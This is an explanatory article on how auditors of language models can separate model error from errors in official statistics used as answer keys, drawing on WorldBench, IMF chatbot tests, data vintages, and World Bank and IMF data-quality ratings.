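# Separating model error from reference-data error when benchmark quality differs across subgroups

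## Why a gap between model and reference is not yet a model error

A language model is a computer program that has learned from a very large body of text and answers questions in ordinary prose. To find out whether a model works worse for some people or places than for others, researchers run an audit. They ask it many questions whose answers they can look up, score the replies, and compare scores across subgroups, such as questions about rich countries and questions about poor ones. The figure or label they score against is the reference. The difference or ratio between two subgroups' scores is the disparity.

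Audits by country have found large disparities. *WorldBench* (Moayeri, Tabassi and Feizi, 2024) measured errors about 1.5 times as large for Sub-Saharan Africa as for North America, and *NaijaFacts* (Afolabi, Kozodoi and colleagues, 2026) measured an average accuracy of 49–50% on American and British official statistics against 20% on Nigerian ones. Both teams treated published statistics as the correct answers. But published statistics are themselves estimates, and poorer countries often have less money and fewer staff to produce them. Some of the disparity might therefore come from errors in the published statistics. We cannot tell how much from the scores alone, as a little algebra shows.

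### Splitting the squared gap

Write T for the true value, meaning the quantity as it is in the world: how many people lived in Paraguay in 2022, say. Hardly anyone ever observes T exactly. The reference R misses T by some amount e_R, the reference error. The model's answer M misses T by e_M, the model error:

R = T + e_R

M = T + e_M

An auditor holds R and M, and subtracts one from the other:

gap = M − R = e_M − e_R

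The true value T cancels out of the gap between model and reference, so anyone can compute the gap without knowing T. For the same reason, we can't tell from the gap alone how much of it is model error. If a model's population figure is a million above the published one, the model may be a million too high, the published figure may be a million too low, or the model may be half a million too high and the published figure half a million too low.

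An audit averages over many items. Gaps above and below zero would cancel, so the auditor squares each gap first, and squaring e_M − e_R gives three terms:

mean(gap²) = mean(e_M²) + mean(e_R²) − 2 × mean(e_M × e_R)

The auditor wants to know mean(e_M²), which measures how far the model is from the truth. The term mean(e_R²) measures how far the reference is from the truth, and it is added in full to the model's score. The last term depends on whether the two errors tend to go in the same direction. For a single item, the product e_M × e_R is positive if both figures are too high or both too low, and negative if they lie on opposite sides of the truth. Its average over all items equals the covariance of the two errors (a measure of how far they rise and fall together) if at least one of the errors averages to zero. Otherwise, the average product also includes the product of the two averages.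 Because the last term is subtracted, errors that the model and the reference have in common make the gap smaller.

The root-mean-square (RMS) size is the square root of the average square, which is in the original units. Because the terms add as squares, a reference error much smaller than the model's adds little to the gap. If the two errors are unrelated, the RMS gap overstates the model's RMS error by about 5% when the reference's RMS error is a third of the model's, and by 41% when they are equal. The overstatement therefore grows as models improve, and with a perfect model the whole gap would be reference error.

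In *Statistical methods for assessing agreement between two methods of clinical measurement*, Bland and Altman (1986) considered how to judge a new measuring device against an older one when neither gives a certainly correct reading. If the older one is the noisier, they warned, "even a new method which is perfect will not agree with it". In their data, seventeen people blew twice into each of two meters that measure how fast a person can breathe out. The two meters' readings differed with a standard deviation (the typical spread around the average) of 38.8 litres per minute. But two readings on the same person differed with a standard deviation of 28.2 on the smaller meter and 21.6 on the larger. If the noise in separate readings is unrelated, reading-to-reading noise accounts for about two-fifths of the squared disagreement between the meters. A clinician can estimate this noise by taking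 a second reading, but no country repeats its census within the same month to see how far the counts differ.

A version of this problem arises in weather forecasting. *Forecast evaluation with imperfect observations and imperfect models* (Naveau and Bessac, 2018) explains that the forecast that scores best against a faulty observation is not necessarily the one closest to the actual weather. In the simplest case, one can subtract the variance of the observation's error from the squared difference between forecast and observation before scoring. This is the formula above with the last term set to zero. It works if an estimate of that variance is already available and the observation's error is uncorrelated with the forecast's.

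Right-or-wrong scoring has the same problem. A wrong label causes a correct answer to be scored as a mistake and a wrong answer that matches the label to be scored as correct. *Quantifying and mitigating the impact of label errors on model disparity metrics* (2023) therefore concludes that fairness audits are only as reliable as the labels in their test data.

### Bias, random error, classical error and shared error

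What a reference error does to the gap depends on its kind.

Bias is the average error, the part that is consistent across items. Nigeria's National Bureau of Statistics, in *Rebasing of Gross Domestic Product (GDP)*, recalculated the size of the economy for 2019 to 2024 with new surveys and better coverage of activities such as livestock farming and informal real estate. The new figure was 41.7% above the old one for 2019, 35.4% above for 2024, and at least a third above for every year in between. If the new figures are right, the old ones were 26% to 29% too low in every one of those years. Averaging over more years would not remove such an error. A model with the correct size of the economy for all six years would have looked badly wrong against the old figures in each of them. The average gap between model and reference equals the model's bias minus the reference's, so it cannot show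 which of them is biased. Even an average gap of zero could mean either that both are accurate or that both are equally biased.

Random error is the part of the error that varies from item to item and averages to zero once bias is removed. The United Nations estimates that the world's maternal mortality ratio for 2023 was 197 deaths per 100,000 live births, and UNICEF's *Maternal mortality declined by 40 per cent between 2000 and 2023* gives an 80% uncertainty interval of 174 to 233. This interval runs from 12% below the estimate to 18% above it, and the true ratio could be on either side of the estimate. Random errors cancel over many items only if the items are separate measurements. In the Nigerian audit by Afolabi and colleagues, 81 of the 100 questions about Nigeria drew on one survey report, so a fault in that survey's sample could recur across most of the benchmark and behave like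 a bias.

Economists define classical error as random error that is uncorrelated with the true value, with the true values of the other variables, and with the errors in measuring those variables (Bound, Brown and Mathiowetz, 2001, *Measurement error in survey data*). In an audit, this means that e_R averages to zero and is unrelated to both T and e_M. Because e_R is unrelated to e_M, the third term vanishes and the squared gap is the sum of the two squared errors. Errors in economic growth rates seem fairly close to classical. Angrist, Goldberg and Jolliffe (2021), in *Why Is Growth in Developing Countries So Hard to Measure?*, found no support for the view that poorer countries' growth figures are less accurate on average, but found them consistently more dispersed.

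Many published figures are partly predictions. According to *US Presidential Party switches are mirrored in global maternal mortality*, the World Bank's maternal mortality figures come from a statistical model that combines data on deaths with fertility, the share of births attended by skilled staff, and GDP. A country with few usable death records will therefore get a figure close to what is typical of similar countries. That figure is too low if the country's hospitals are unusually bad and too high if they are unusually good. *Bias from Classical and Other Forms of Measurement Error* shows more generally that when a reported value is a best prediction, its error is uncorrelated with the reported value and must be correlated with the true one.

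Shared error is error that the model and the reference have in common. Suppose a language model has no stored figure for a country's maternal mortality and produces one that fits the country's poverty, and the official estimate also relied on GDP. If the country's true mortality is unusual for its income, both figures will be wrong in the same direction, even though neither was copied from the other.

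Copying is the more obvious route. Lopez-Lira, Tang and Zhu (2025), in *The Memorization Problem*, found that OpenAI's GPT-4o could reproduce past unemployment rates to a tenth of a percentage point, and exact stock index levels for some dates. Crane, Karra and Soto (2025), in *Total Recall?*, found that Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet came close to the published American unemployment and inflation figures back to the Second World War. It did much worse on GDP growth, where its answers blended the first published number with later revisions, whichever of the two the researchers asked for. So a model can also carry over the error of an old vintage, an earlier version of a statistic. These American series are widely circulated and well measured. Copying does the most harm to an audit where a figure is widely repeated and wrong.

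Atmospheric scientists guard against the same problem. *Distilling deep optical flow stereo methods to retrieve dense three-dimensional wind fields* (2026) tests satellite wind measurements against weather balloons, and assumes that this comparison alone cannot separate the satellite's error from the balloon's. When estimating each instrument's own error, the study leaves out ERA5, a global reconstruction of past weather. ERA5 agrees closely with the balloons, but that agreement is inflated because balloon readings are among the data used to produce it. A language model's agreement with a reference can be inflated in much the same way if its training text included the reference.

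### Three worlds behind one audit

Suppose an audit measures an RMS gap of 10.2% for rich countries and 22.4% for poor ones, so the model looks 2.2 times as bad for poor countries. All errors here are percentages of the true value, which simplifies the arithmetic, but real audits have to divide by something observable, such as the published figure.

In world A the model errs by 10% in both groups. The reference errs by 2% for rich countries and 20% for poor ones, and its errors are unrelated to the model's. The gap between model and reference is therefore √(10² + 2²) = 10.2% for rich countries and √(10² + 20²) = 22.4% for poor ones. The whole disparity comes from the reference, since the model's error is the same in both groups.

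In world B the reference error is 2% in both groups, while the model error is 10% for rich countries and 22.3% for poor ones. The gap is again 10.2% for rich countries and √(22.3² + 2²) ≈ 22.4% for poor ones. Here the disparity is real, and almost all of it comes from the model.

The auditors in worlds A and B see the same two numbers, but one should report that the model is equally accurate for rich and poor countries, and the other that its error is more than twice as large for poor countries.

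In World C, the rich countries are unchanged, but for poor countries the model has learned to repeat the published figures, which are 20% wrong. Model error and reference error are therefore the same on every item for those countries, and the formula gives 20² + 20² − 2 × 20² = 0. The model appears to have no error on poor countries, although its error there is twice its error on rich ones.

| World | Reference error, poor countries | Model error, poor countries | Measured gap, poor countries | Measured disparity (poor ÷ rich) | Disparity in model error (poor ÷ rich) |
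|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20% | 10% | 22.4% | 2.2 | 1.0 |
| B | 2% | 22.3% | 22.4% | 2.2 | 2.2 |
| C | 20% | 20% | 0% | 0 | 2.0 |

Paraguay provides a real case of the reference error in world C. Its official 2015 projection put the 2022 population at 7,453,695, but the 2022 census produced a preliminary count of 6,109,644 (MercoPress, 2023, *Paraguay's population below 2015 projections, census shows*). If we take the census count as the truth, which it only approximates, the projection was 22% too high. A model that had learned the projection would have scored perfectly against it, but the same answer would have been 22% too high against the census count.

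An auditor with a good estimate of the reference's error can subtract it when the two errors are unrelated, as in worlds A and B. When they are correlated, the auditor also needs to know the correlation. Suppose the reference errs by 20% for poor countries, as in world A, but its errors have a correlation of 0.5 with the model's, because the model has absorbed some published figures and guessed at others. If the measured gap is still 22.4%, solving the formula for the model's error gives 24%, compared with 10% in world A.

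A reference that is equally bad everywhere also distorts comparisons between groups. If the model's RMS error is 10% for rich countries and 20% for poor ones, and the reference has an unrelated 10% error in both, the RMS gaps are 14.1% and 22.4%, so a true ratio of 2 appears as about 1.6. The difference between the squared gaps is still correct, at 300. When reference error is expected to be equal in both groups, it is therefore better to subtract squared gaps than to divide RMS gaps.

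Asking more questions makes the two measured gaps more precise, but it doesn't separate the three unknown terms combined in each gap.

### The order of work

An audit should first define what the model's answer is meant to match. If it claims only that the model reproduces a named official figure from a named vintage, the reference is correct by definition, so the reference error e_R is zero and the gap is the model's error. For example, 7,453,695 is the right answer to a question about Paraguay's 2015 projection. Model error and reference error need to be separated only when the audit makes a claim about the world.

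Subgroup comparisons need a rating of the reference data for each subgroup before anyone interprets a disparity, because a 2% error in the answer key can be ignored next to a 10% model error, but a 20% error cannot. If the ratings differ between groups, a simple next test is to repeat the comparison on facts that statisticians measure well for every group. As long as the model's errors on those facts resemble its errors elsewhere, the disparity would disappear if it came from reference error and remain if it came from model error.

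When the badly measured facts are the ones that matter, the auditor needs an estimate of mean(e_R²) for each group, either from independent sources for the same quantity or from re-checking a sample of the reference by hand. The auditor also needs some evidence on the product term, especially on whether the model learned the reference. Part of this usually stays unknown, so the auditor has to work out how far the disparity could move across all plausible values of the missing terms and report that range along with the measured gap.

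## Deciding whether the model is judged against a published figure or the true value

An auditor can judge a model by whether it reproduces a named official figure (the published-figure target) or by how close it comes to the actual quantity (the true-value target).

A published figure can be far from the true value. *Instilling Trust through Statistics* (Kroese, 2025), by the chief statistician of the International Monetary Fund, reports that Argentina's official inflation figures began to diverge from independent estimates in the mid-2000s, and that by 2007 private analysts put inflation at up to three times the official rate. Suppose the official rate is 10% and the true rate is 30%. A model that answers 10% is exactly right for a historian writing about what the government published, but 20 percentage points too low for a union negotiating wages, which needs the true rate.

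### What each target makes of reference error

Under the true-value target, all reference error counts, including errors that the model has memorised.

Under the published-figure target, none of it counts, and memorising the official figure is the very ability that the audit tests. The gap can still mislead, though, if the answer key holds a different figure from the one the question asks for. Write P for the figure that the question asks for. Then

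gap = M − R = (M − P) − (R − P)

This is the earlier formula with the published figure P in place of the true value T. The last bracket is the mismatch between the answer key and the question. The key may use the wrong year, a different definition, another agency's figure or another data vintage. Like reference error, a mismatch adds to the squared gap and can be larger for some subgroups than for others. An auditor can look up P but not T, so careful checking can eliminate a mismatch, which is rarely possible for reference error.

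### WorldBench under the two targets

Moayeri and colleagues built WorldBench from the database of the World Bank, a development lender that publishes statistics on nearly every country. They chose 11 indicators, among them population, GDP, unemployment, maternal mortality, access to electricity and the share of women in parliament. About 200 countries had data for each indicator, which made 2,225 questions, and the researchers put them to 20 models released in 2023, including GPT-4, Gemini and Llama 2. The reference for each question was the average of the World Bank's values for 2020 to 2022, or of whichever of those years had a value. They scored each answer by

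error = |M − R| / max(M, R)

which is 0 for an exact match and approaches 1 as the two numbers move apart. An answer of twice the reference scores 0.5, and so does an answer of half the reference.

The average error was 0.316 for North America and 0.461 for Sub-Saharan Africa. It rose from 0.346 for high-income countries to 0.480 for low-income ones. The 15 countries with the lowest errors were all high-income, and the 15 with the highest were all low-income.

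Moayeri and colleagues call the World Bank's values the ground truth and write that "data quality and licensing is assured" because the source is globally reputable. That assurance of quality is unnecessary if the model is judged against the published figure. If it is judged against the true value, the World Bank's reputation is a reason to trust that it passes on the best figures it has, but not a reason to think those figures are equally good for Norway and Chad.

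In the paper's limitations section, the researchers similarly say they don't expect any model to reach zero error, because some quantities change a good deal from year to year and the World Bank's numbers may differ from the United Nations' numbers. They still think the comparison between countries is sound, since such volatility is present everywhere. That argument requires the volatility to be about the same size in every group, but they report it by indicator, not by income group.

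Reference error probably can't explain most of the 2023 scores. An answer that scores 0.48 is off by a factor of about 1.9, and one that scores 0.346 by a factor of about 1.5. Most World Bank figures are likely much closer to the truth than that. It is less clear how much of the *difference* between the groups comes from reference error. Even without further evidence about data quality, we can say that these models reproduced the World Bank's published figures less well for low-income countries.

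### Why the retrieval result is about copying

WorldBench tested the same Cohere model with and without retrieval, a web search whose results the model reads before it answers. Retrieval cut the average error from 0.416 to 0.231 and seemed to remove the disparity between income groups. The difference between the groups with the highest and lowest error fell from 0.15 to 0.02, about what a random sorting of countries would give.

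If the model is judged against published figures, this is good news, and it is also evidence about the cause. The published figures for poor countries are on the web, and the model could use them about as well as the figures for rich countries once it had them.

We learn much less from the retrieval test if the target is the true value. Pages that repeat World Bank figures are common, and a model that copies a figure also copies any error in it. Suppose the model had copied every figure exactly, and the World Bank's figures were off by an average of 0.03 for high-income countries and 0.15 for low-income ones, on the same error scale. The measured disparity would be zero, but the disparity in distance from the truth would be 0.12, not far below the 0.15 that the model showed without retrieval. These reference errors are invented, but the retrieval test does not rule them out.

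The model's answers probably moved closer to the truth in both groups, since an official estimate is usually more accurate than a model's guess, but they may not have moved equally close.

### Wrong year, wrong definition, wrong source, wrong vintage

Even a published-figure audit goes wrong if the key doesn't match the question, and WorldBench gives an unusually clear view of how.

WorldBench's standard questions did not name a year, and its reference was usually a three-year average that no agency had published. A model that gave the World Bank's exact 2022 GDP for every country would therefore have had an average error of 0.086. For maternal mortality and carbon dioxide emissions, the World Bank had no data later than 2020, so the reference was the 2020 value. When the researchers used a single year instead of the three-year average, the reference changed by 5.6% on average across all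 indicators, by about 10% for women in parliament, and by less than 1% for agricultural land.

In one reply, a model cited World Bank data for a particular year as the source of its number. The number differed from that year's figure by 0.383 and from the next year's figure by less than 0.04.

Moayeri and colleagues tested whether the missing year had caused the disparity. They repeated the questions with a year in them, leaving out GPT-4 to save money:

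| Average error | No year named | 2021 named | 2016 named |
|---|---|---|---|
| North America | 0.325 | 0.336 | 0.302 |
| Sub-Saharan Africa | 0.475 | 0.440 | 0.475 |
| High-income countries | 0.356 | 0.333 | 0.351 |
| Low-income countries | 0.497 | 0.466 | 0.498 |

The difference between income groups barely changes (0.141, 0.133 and 0.147). The regional ratio varies more. Sub-Saharan Africa's error is 1.3 times North America's when the question names 2021 and 1.6 times when it names 2016. One likely reason is that the World Bank's North America has only three members (Bermuda, Canada and the United States), so a few answers can shift its average. An unclear year doesn't explain the income disparity. But we can't use this test to check whether the World Bank figures are right, because all three columns use them as the answer key.

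A model's measured error can depend on which definition the reference figure uses. In *Why the official statistics community needs StatGPT*, Tebrake (2025) showed an IMF advisory committee a chatbot's answer of 117.1 for government debt. The IMF's October 2024 figures were 123.256 for gross debt and 97.594 for net debt, which subtracts the government's financial assets. The answer is 5% below the gross figure and 20% above the net one. An auditor who asked about "debt" and used the net figure as the correct answer would record a percentage error four times as large as one who used the gross figure.

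An indicator's definition can also change while its name stays the same. The World Bank's *WDI Quarterly Update* (2026) reports that in July 2026 the bank replaced the percentile ranks in its governance indicators with an absolute scale from 0 to 100. Percentile ranks also run from 0 to 100, so nobody could tell from the number alone that a model had answered on the old scale.

Tebrake's slides list 20 places where a user might find growth and inflation figures for the G7, the group of seven large rich economies, and 11 different measures the user might mean. Some agencies publish estimates that aren't a national office's own count. For instance, the World Bank's labour-market series include modelled estimates from the International Labour Organization, a United Nations agency, which the Bank replaced with newer ones in January 2025, according to its *Summary* (2025). If a model gives the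 national survey's unemployment rate, its answer may be a real official figure and still not match the benchmark's answer key.

Statistical agencies revise figures long after the event. The Market Research Society's *Inaccuracies of Generative AI based Search tools for extracting data* (2025) describes a test in which two data scientists asked a range of chatbots in June 2025 for Britain's quarterly GDP growth in 1973. The Office for National Statistics (ONS) gave 4.9%, 0.2%, −0.9% and −0.4%, while ChatGPT answered 5.0%, 0.1%, −0.9% and −0.4%. The testers then found two ONS pages with different numbers for what looked like the same measure, apparently because the ONS had revised the first two quarters of 1973 at some point after 2018. ChatGPT's answer was off in only those two quarters, so it may well have been repeating the older official figures. If so, its answer exactly matched an earlier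 vintage of the data.

These British revisions are tiny, but others are not. A comparison of five archived editions on the World Bank's data blog shows that a change of accounting standards in 2013 altered the whole American GDP series back to 1980. Kroese notes that one revision increased the measured size of Nigeria's economy by almost 60%. If the countries with the largest revisions are also the poorer ones, an answer key from the wrong vintage creates a disparity in measured error by itself.

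Chatbots make this harder to spot. In *Protecting data quality in the AI era of official statistics* (2026), the OECD warns that a chatbot can lose the reference period and the revision footnote when it passes on a statistic, and that AI systems have no built-in way of knowing whether a source has since changed. It cites an experiment in which researchers asked ChatGPT to assess 217 retracted research articles, 30 times each. None of the 6,510 replies mentioned a retraction.

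### What happens when the question does name the figure

The IMF has run a fairly clean test of the published-figure target. Tebrake, Boukherouaa and colleagues (2026), in *StatGPT*, asked ChatGPT and other chatbots for a table of growth rates for the G7 countries from 2018 to 2025. The prompt told them to take the data from the latest issue of the *World Economic Outlook*, the IMF's regular forecast report. The blog Conversable Economist quotes the procedure and the results for ChatGPT:

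| How the researchers entered the prompt | Number of times | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| In one conversation | 10 | 34% |
| In separate conversations | 10 | 17% |
| In one conversation, with the report loaded | 5 | 14% |

The percentages can't be shares of whole tables, since 34% of ten is not a whole number, so they presumably count single figures.

All seven countries are rich, so weak statistics in poor countries did not affect this result. The prompt specifies the publication, so any other number is wrong, however close it is to the truth. The only ambiguity is in the word "latest". Which issue is the latest depends on the date, so a model that answered from an older issue would have given real IMF figures and still failed.

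Five runs in a single conversation are too few to show that the drop from 17% to 14% came from loading the report. They do show that a model can have the right source available and still copy it incorrectly, a caution worth reading alongside the WorldBench retrieval result. Kroese described the same failure in December 2025 and added that most of the wrong numbers were close to the right ones, though current models may do better. A WorldBench-style score hardly penalises close errors, while an exact-match score counts them in full, so an auditor should decide in advance which score matters to the user.

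The IMF's remedy, as Tebrake and colleagues describe it, is a tool also called StatGPT. The language model turns the user's question into a query to an official database, and the tool returns the figure stored there instead of one the model generates. This design meets the published-figure target, but it would also have returned Argentina's official inflation rate for 2007 unchanged, although that rate is widely considered too low.

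Naming the vintage in a question helps only if the model can keep vintages apart. Crane and colleagues tested this on Claude 3.5 Sonnet without web search. They asked for American GDP growth in each quarter, once as first released and once after all revisions, and averaged ten replies to each question. They then found the blend of the two official series that best matched the model's answers for 1980 to 2019. When they asked for the revised figure, the best blend was 59% revised and 41% first release. When they asked for the first release, it was 66% first release and 34% revised. Naming the vintage moved the answers towards it, but they still contained a substantial share of the other.

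The choice of vintage also changed how accurate the model appeared. For the 2010s, its RMS error was 0.55 percentage points when it was asked for the first release and scored against it, and 1.07 points when the revised figure was used for both. For the 1990s, the error was larger for the first release, at 1.36 points compared with 1.12 for the revised figure.

Revisions matter for subgroup comparisons, although Crane and colleagues tested only American series. When a statistic has been revised many times, the model's training text contains several official answers, and the model may blend them. If the target is the published figure, the blended answer is a model error. But the cause would lie partly in how often the agency revised the figure, and more training on questions about poor countries wouldn't necessarily fix it.

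The same study gives a reason to name the period a statistic covers instead of asking for "the latest figure". For 13 monthly indicators, the researchers asked the model which month's data were the newest available on each day of a 60-week period starting in January 2014. The model mostly cited data that were not yet out on fewer than 7% of days for any single indicator, but on 20.2% of days it did so for at least one of the 13. Changing the prompt to make the model less cautious improved its answers on construction spending and worsened them on inflation.

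### Pinning the figure in the question

The steps below remove mismatches from a published-figure audit. Most are clerical, and all take less work if done before the models answer.

1. **Write the sentence the audit should end with.** "The model reproduces the World Bank's unemployment rates less accurately for low-income countries" needs the published-figure target. "The model is less accurate about unemployment in low-income countries" needs the true-value target.

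2. **Pin the indicator.** Copy the official title and the unit into the question, and keep the database code in the audit's records. The World Bank has separate codes for GDP at current prices and GDP at constant prices, and "GDP" alone could mean either.

3. **Pin the source.** Use one producer for all countries. Afolabi and colleagues did this when they extended their benchmark to 54 African countries, because sources disagree.

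4. **Pin the year.** Use the same year for every country. In one of WorldBench's alternative keys, "the most recent year" meant 2022 for most countries and as early as 2017 for some. The year should also lie well before the end of the model's training text: in the Federal Reserve study, errors for most series roughly doubled over the last year before that date. A recent year would also put countries that publish late at a disadvantage. If a country has no figure for the chosen year, leave it out and report how many countries each subgroup lost, because the gaps may well fall mostly on the poorest.

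5. **Pin the vintage.** Name the edition by date, and save the file. The World Bank itself warns that revisions may cause discrepancies between one edition and the next, and an update of its governance indicators changed figures for earlier years too. Anyone can retrieve an old edition later, since the World Bank's *World Development Indicators* site offers archived versions from 1989 onwards. The UK Data Service's *DOI change log* goes further and gives each update of the database its own permanent identifier, which an auditor can cite.

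6. **Pin the subgroups.** The World Bank also updates its list of low-, middle- and high-income countries, so the list needs a date as well.

7. **Sort the wrong answers.** Score every answer against the named figure first, and report that score as the main result. Then compare each wrong answer with the neighbouring years, the other vintages and the closest related definitions. Count a match only if the numbers agree after rounding, since with enough candidates a vague guess will land near one of them. A model that gives last year's figure needs a different fix from a model that makes a number up.

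8. **Ask again without the pins.** If the disparity changes when the question no longer names the source, year and vintage, part of it came from ambiguity. WorldBench's test with named years is a version of this step.

An example of a fully specified question is "What was Kenya's unemployment rate in 2019, as a percentage of the total labour force (modelled ILO estimate), in the World Bank's World Development Indicators as updated on 28 January 2025?"

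The wording of the question should change under the true-value target. The question should still fix the year and the definition, because otherwise there is more than one true value. It should not name the source, because asking what the World Bank published encourages the model to recall the World Bank's figure, and the audit then tests the published-figure target again. "What share of Kenya's labour force was out of work and looking for a job in 2019?" is better. The auditor records the source and vintage separately, and would normally choose the latest revised figure, on the assumption that revisions bring a statistic closer to the truth. That assumption usually holds, but rating the reference has to start with checking it.

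### Which target suits which user

The right target depends on what someone will do with the answer.

| User | What the user needs | Target |
|---|---|---|
| Journalist or student who cites an official statistic | The figure in the edition cited | Published figure |
| Analyst who fills a spreadsheet from a named report | Every digit of the published number | Published figure |
| Official who applies a rule tied to a statistic | The figure that the rule refers to, right or wrong | Published figure |
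| Statistical office that checks how chatbots relay its data | Its own current figure | Published figure |
| Health planner who orders vaccines | The number of children who actually live there | True value |
| Researcher who claims that models know less about poor countries | The actual state of those countries | True value |

The OECD wants statistical offices to take on the monitoring in the fourth row, which they can do without determining how good their own figures are.

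It is less clear which standard suits people who ask a chatbot how many people live in their country. They presumably want the true number but would accept the best official estimate. For them, comparing the model with published figures is a reasonable proxy for checking its accuracy only where the official estimate is good. An auditor serving these users can report how well the model matches the published figure for every subgroup, but should claim that the model is accurate only for subgroups with reliable reference data.

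If a model reproduces published figures less accurately for some subgroups than for others, that disparity is still worth reporting. A Nigerian analyst who can't get Nigeria's official figures from a chatbot has a worse tool than a British analyst who can get Britain's, even if some of the Nigerian figures are wrong.

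## Rating the reference country by country

To judge a model against the true value, an auditor needs to know how far each published figure might be from that value. Statistical offices rarely publish an estimate of this error, so the auditor has to judge it from how the office made the figure, how old the underlying data are, and how much the country's earlier figures changed when better data came in.

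### How a national statistic is made

Many of a country's published statistics rest on a census, an attempt to count everyone, usually once in ten years. Census takers miss some people and count others twice. Larger errors can build up afterwards, because until the next census the statistical office projects the population forward from births, deaths and migration. India last held a census in 2011, and the IMF's *India 2025 Article IV Consultation* (2025) recommends making a new one a priority.

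For most facts about living conditions, statistical offices use household surveys, in which interviewers question a sample of households. Sampling error shrinks as the sample grows, but other errors don't. People forget what they ate last week or understate their income. Offices also draw the sample from a list of census areas, and if the census is old, the list leaves out neighbourhoods built since.

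Business records, such as tax returns, customs forms and company accounts, cover only the businesses that file them, and most street traders and small farmers don't.

India's statistics office divides money values by a price index to separate real growth from rising prices. India has no producer price index, so the office uses wholesale prices instead. It also makes heavy use of single deflation, which applies one price index both to what an industry sells and to what it buys. Suppose bakeries sell bread for 100 and buy flour and fuel for 60, so that their value added, the part that counts towards GDP, is 40. Next year they bake the same amount of bread with the same amount of flour and fuel. The price of bread is unchanged, but flour and fuel cost 10% less, so value added in money rises to 100 − 54 = 46. Dividing by the unchanged bread price gives real growth of 15%. Separate price indexes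 for sales and purchases would give the correct answer, zero.

Statistical offices measure the whole economy in detail only for a base year, then update the figure for each activity using cheaper indicators such as cement sales or tax receipts. An industry that was tiny in the base year can therefore still look tiny in the statistics long after it has grown large. Nigeria used 1990 as its base year until 2014, and in 1990 a state monopoly ran an unreliable landline network. After the 2014 update, telecommunications made up 8.5% of GDP, according to the Carnegie Council.

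Where data are missing, statistical offices impute them, or fill the gap with a plausible value. For example, they impute the rent homeowners would pay for their own homes and the value of the maize a farming family grows and eats. A modelled estimate is a calculation of the whole figure for a year in which nobody collected data.

Errors travel down this chain. A survey that uses an outdated census list yields a wrong figure for household spending. That figure enters GDP, which some agencies then use to project poverty. The 11 WorldBench indicators for one country are therefore not independent. If an auditor finds weak figures for several of them, one outdated census may be the cause.

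### What a capacity score measures

The most complete country ratings are the World Bank's Statistical Performance Indicators (SPI). Prinsloo and Stacy (2026), in *The State of Development Data*, describe them as a score from 0 to 100 that combines 51 indicators under five headings, called pillars:

| Pillar | What it measures |
|---|---|
| Data use | Whether people and institutions use the country's statistics, and whether the statistics meet their needs |
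| Data services | Whether users can get at the data, for example online |
| Data products | Whether the country produces the key statistics |
| Data sources | Whether it has the censuses, surveys and records to produce them from |
| Data infrastructure | Laws, money and methods behind the system |

According to the World Bank's *New Statistical Performance Indicators (SPI) data release* (2025), 188 economies with over 99% of the world's people now have an overall score, up from 167 in 2016. Scores rose steadily until 2021, had largely flattened by 2023 and stayed flat in 2024. From 2016 to 2024 the average rose by 10 points in low-income countries and by 12 in high-income ones, so the gap did not narrow.

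The indicators record whether a survey took place, whether a law exists and whether the numbers are online, so the score doesn't measure the size of errors. A score of 60 doesn't mean that a country's figures are 40% wrong, or twice as wrong as those of a country that scores 80. Surveys, laws and online access should improve statistics, but a government can provide most of them without making any figure more accurate. Since 2016 the average score for data services has risen by 25% and the score for data sources by only 3%, so part of the global improvement is better access to figures from much the same surveys. For an audit, the data-sources pillar is more useful than the overall score.

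Greater statistical capacity may make it easier to manipulate figures. Angrist and colleagues found no sign that developing countries manipulate growth figures more than rich ones. In *Averting statistical tragedies*, an Inquirer column about that study, co-author Pinelopi Goldberg adds that middle-income countries look more problematic than poor ones, perhaps because an office needs some sophistication to manipulate its accounts. Argentina's inflation figures in 2007 fit this explanation. Although it is only a suggestion, it is a reason not to assume that error falls smoothly as capacity rises. In *Illuminating Economic Growth*, Hu and Yao (2019) estimate a statistical model that lets the error in official GDP per person depend on capacity and uses night-time lights as a second measurement.

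The SPI pages are more informative about the age of the data. Among low- and middle-income economies, the median year of the latest survey is 2019 for labour force, 2020 for poverty and 2015 for health. In nearly six out of ten of these economies, the latest poverty survey is more than five years old. Prinsloo and Stacy count more than 30 economies where the labour force, health, business, agriculture and poverty surveys are all older than that, and another 46 where four of the five are.

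A survey's age matters most when the quantity it measures changes fast. A ten-year-old vaccination rate may be badly wrong, while a land area measurement of the same age is fine.

Prinsloo and Stacy also report that 52 economies still calculate GDP using the 1993 edition of an international manual that was replaced in 2008. Using the old edition may not distort GDP much by itself. One change in the 2008 edition was to count research and development as investment, and when the United States adopted this in 2013, its GDP rose by a few per cent. The effect is likely to be smaller for a country that does little research. An old manual is worrying mainly because an office that still uses one has often not updated its base year or its business surveys either.

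Income is a poor substitute for rating each country's reference data directly. The World Bank lists Burkina Faso, Senegal, Uzbekistan, the Philippines and Mexico as scoring far higher than expected for their GDP per person, and Equatorial Guinea, Libya, Dominica, Turkmenistan, and St Kitts and Nevis as scoring far lower. An auditor who rates references by income group will therefore underrate Burkina Faso's data and overrate Libya's.

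### The IMF's letter grades

The IMF grades the data of its member countries too, in the report that follows its regular review of each economy. It calls these reviews surveillance. The IMF's *Data Provision to the Fund for Surveillance Purposes* (2026), a handbook for its staff, defines four grades:

- **A:** the data are adequate for surveillance.
- **B:** the data are broadly adequate.
- **C:** the data have shortcomings that "somewhat hamper" surveillance.
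- **D:** the data have shortcomings that "significantly hamper" it.

Staff answer a questionnaire on each sector of the statistics: national accounts (which include GDP), prices, government finance, trade and foreign payments, and banking. A template turns the answers into numbers from 1 to 4 and takes the median. Staff can override the median, but they have to explain why.

The IMF's 2025 report, for example, gives India a B overall and for every sector except national accounts, which get a C. Within national accounts, timeliness gets an A, the level of detail a B and coverage a C. The median of those three grades is a B, but the staff gave coverage more weight. They object to the 2011/12 base year, the use of wholesale prices and single deflation, sizeable discrepancies between GDP measured by production and by spending, and weak data on the informal sector. According to the report, India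 planned to publish a new GDP series in early 2026. The C applies to the old series and should not be carried over to the new one.

These reasons are more useful to an auditor than the letter grade. The handbook states that the grades assess only whether IMF staff can do their job with the data, not whether a country follows the latest statistical standards. In its example, staff might give a country whose base year is more than ten years old a B for coverage if its economy has hardly changed, but a C if it is a fast-changing emerging market. That makes some sense for an audit as well, since an old base year does more harm in a changing economy. But the handbook also tells staff to give weak budget data more weight if a country is deep in debt, and debt has no bearing on how wrong the budget figures are.

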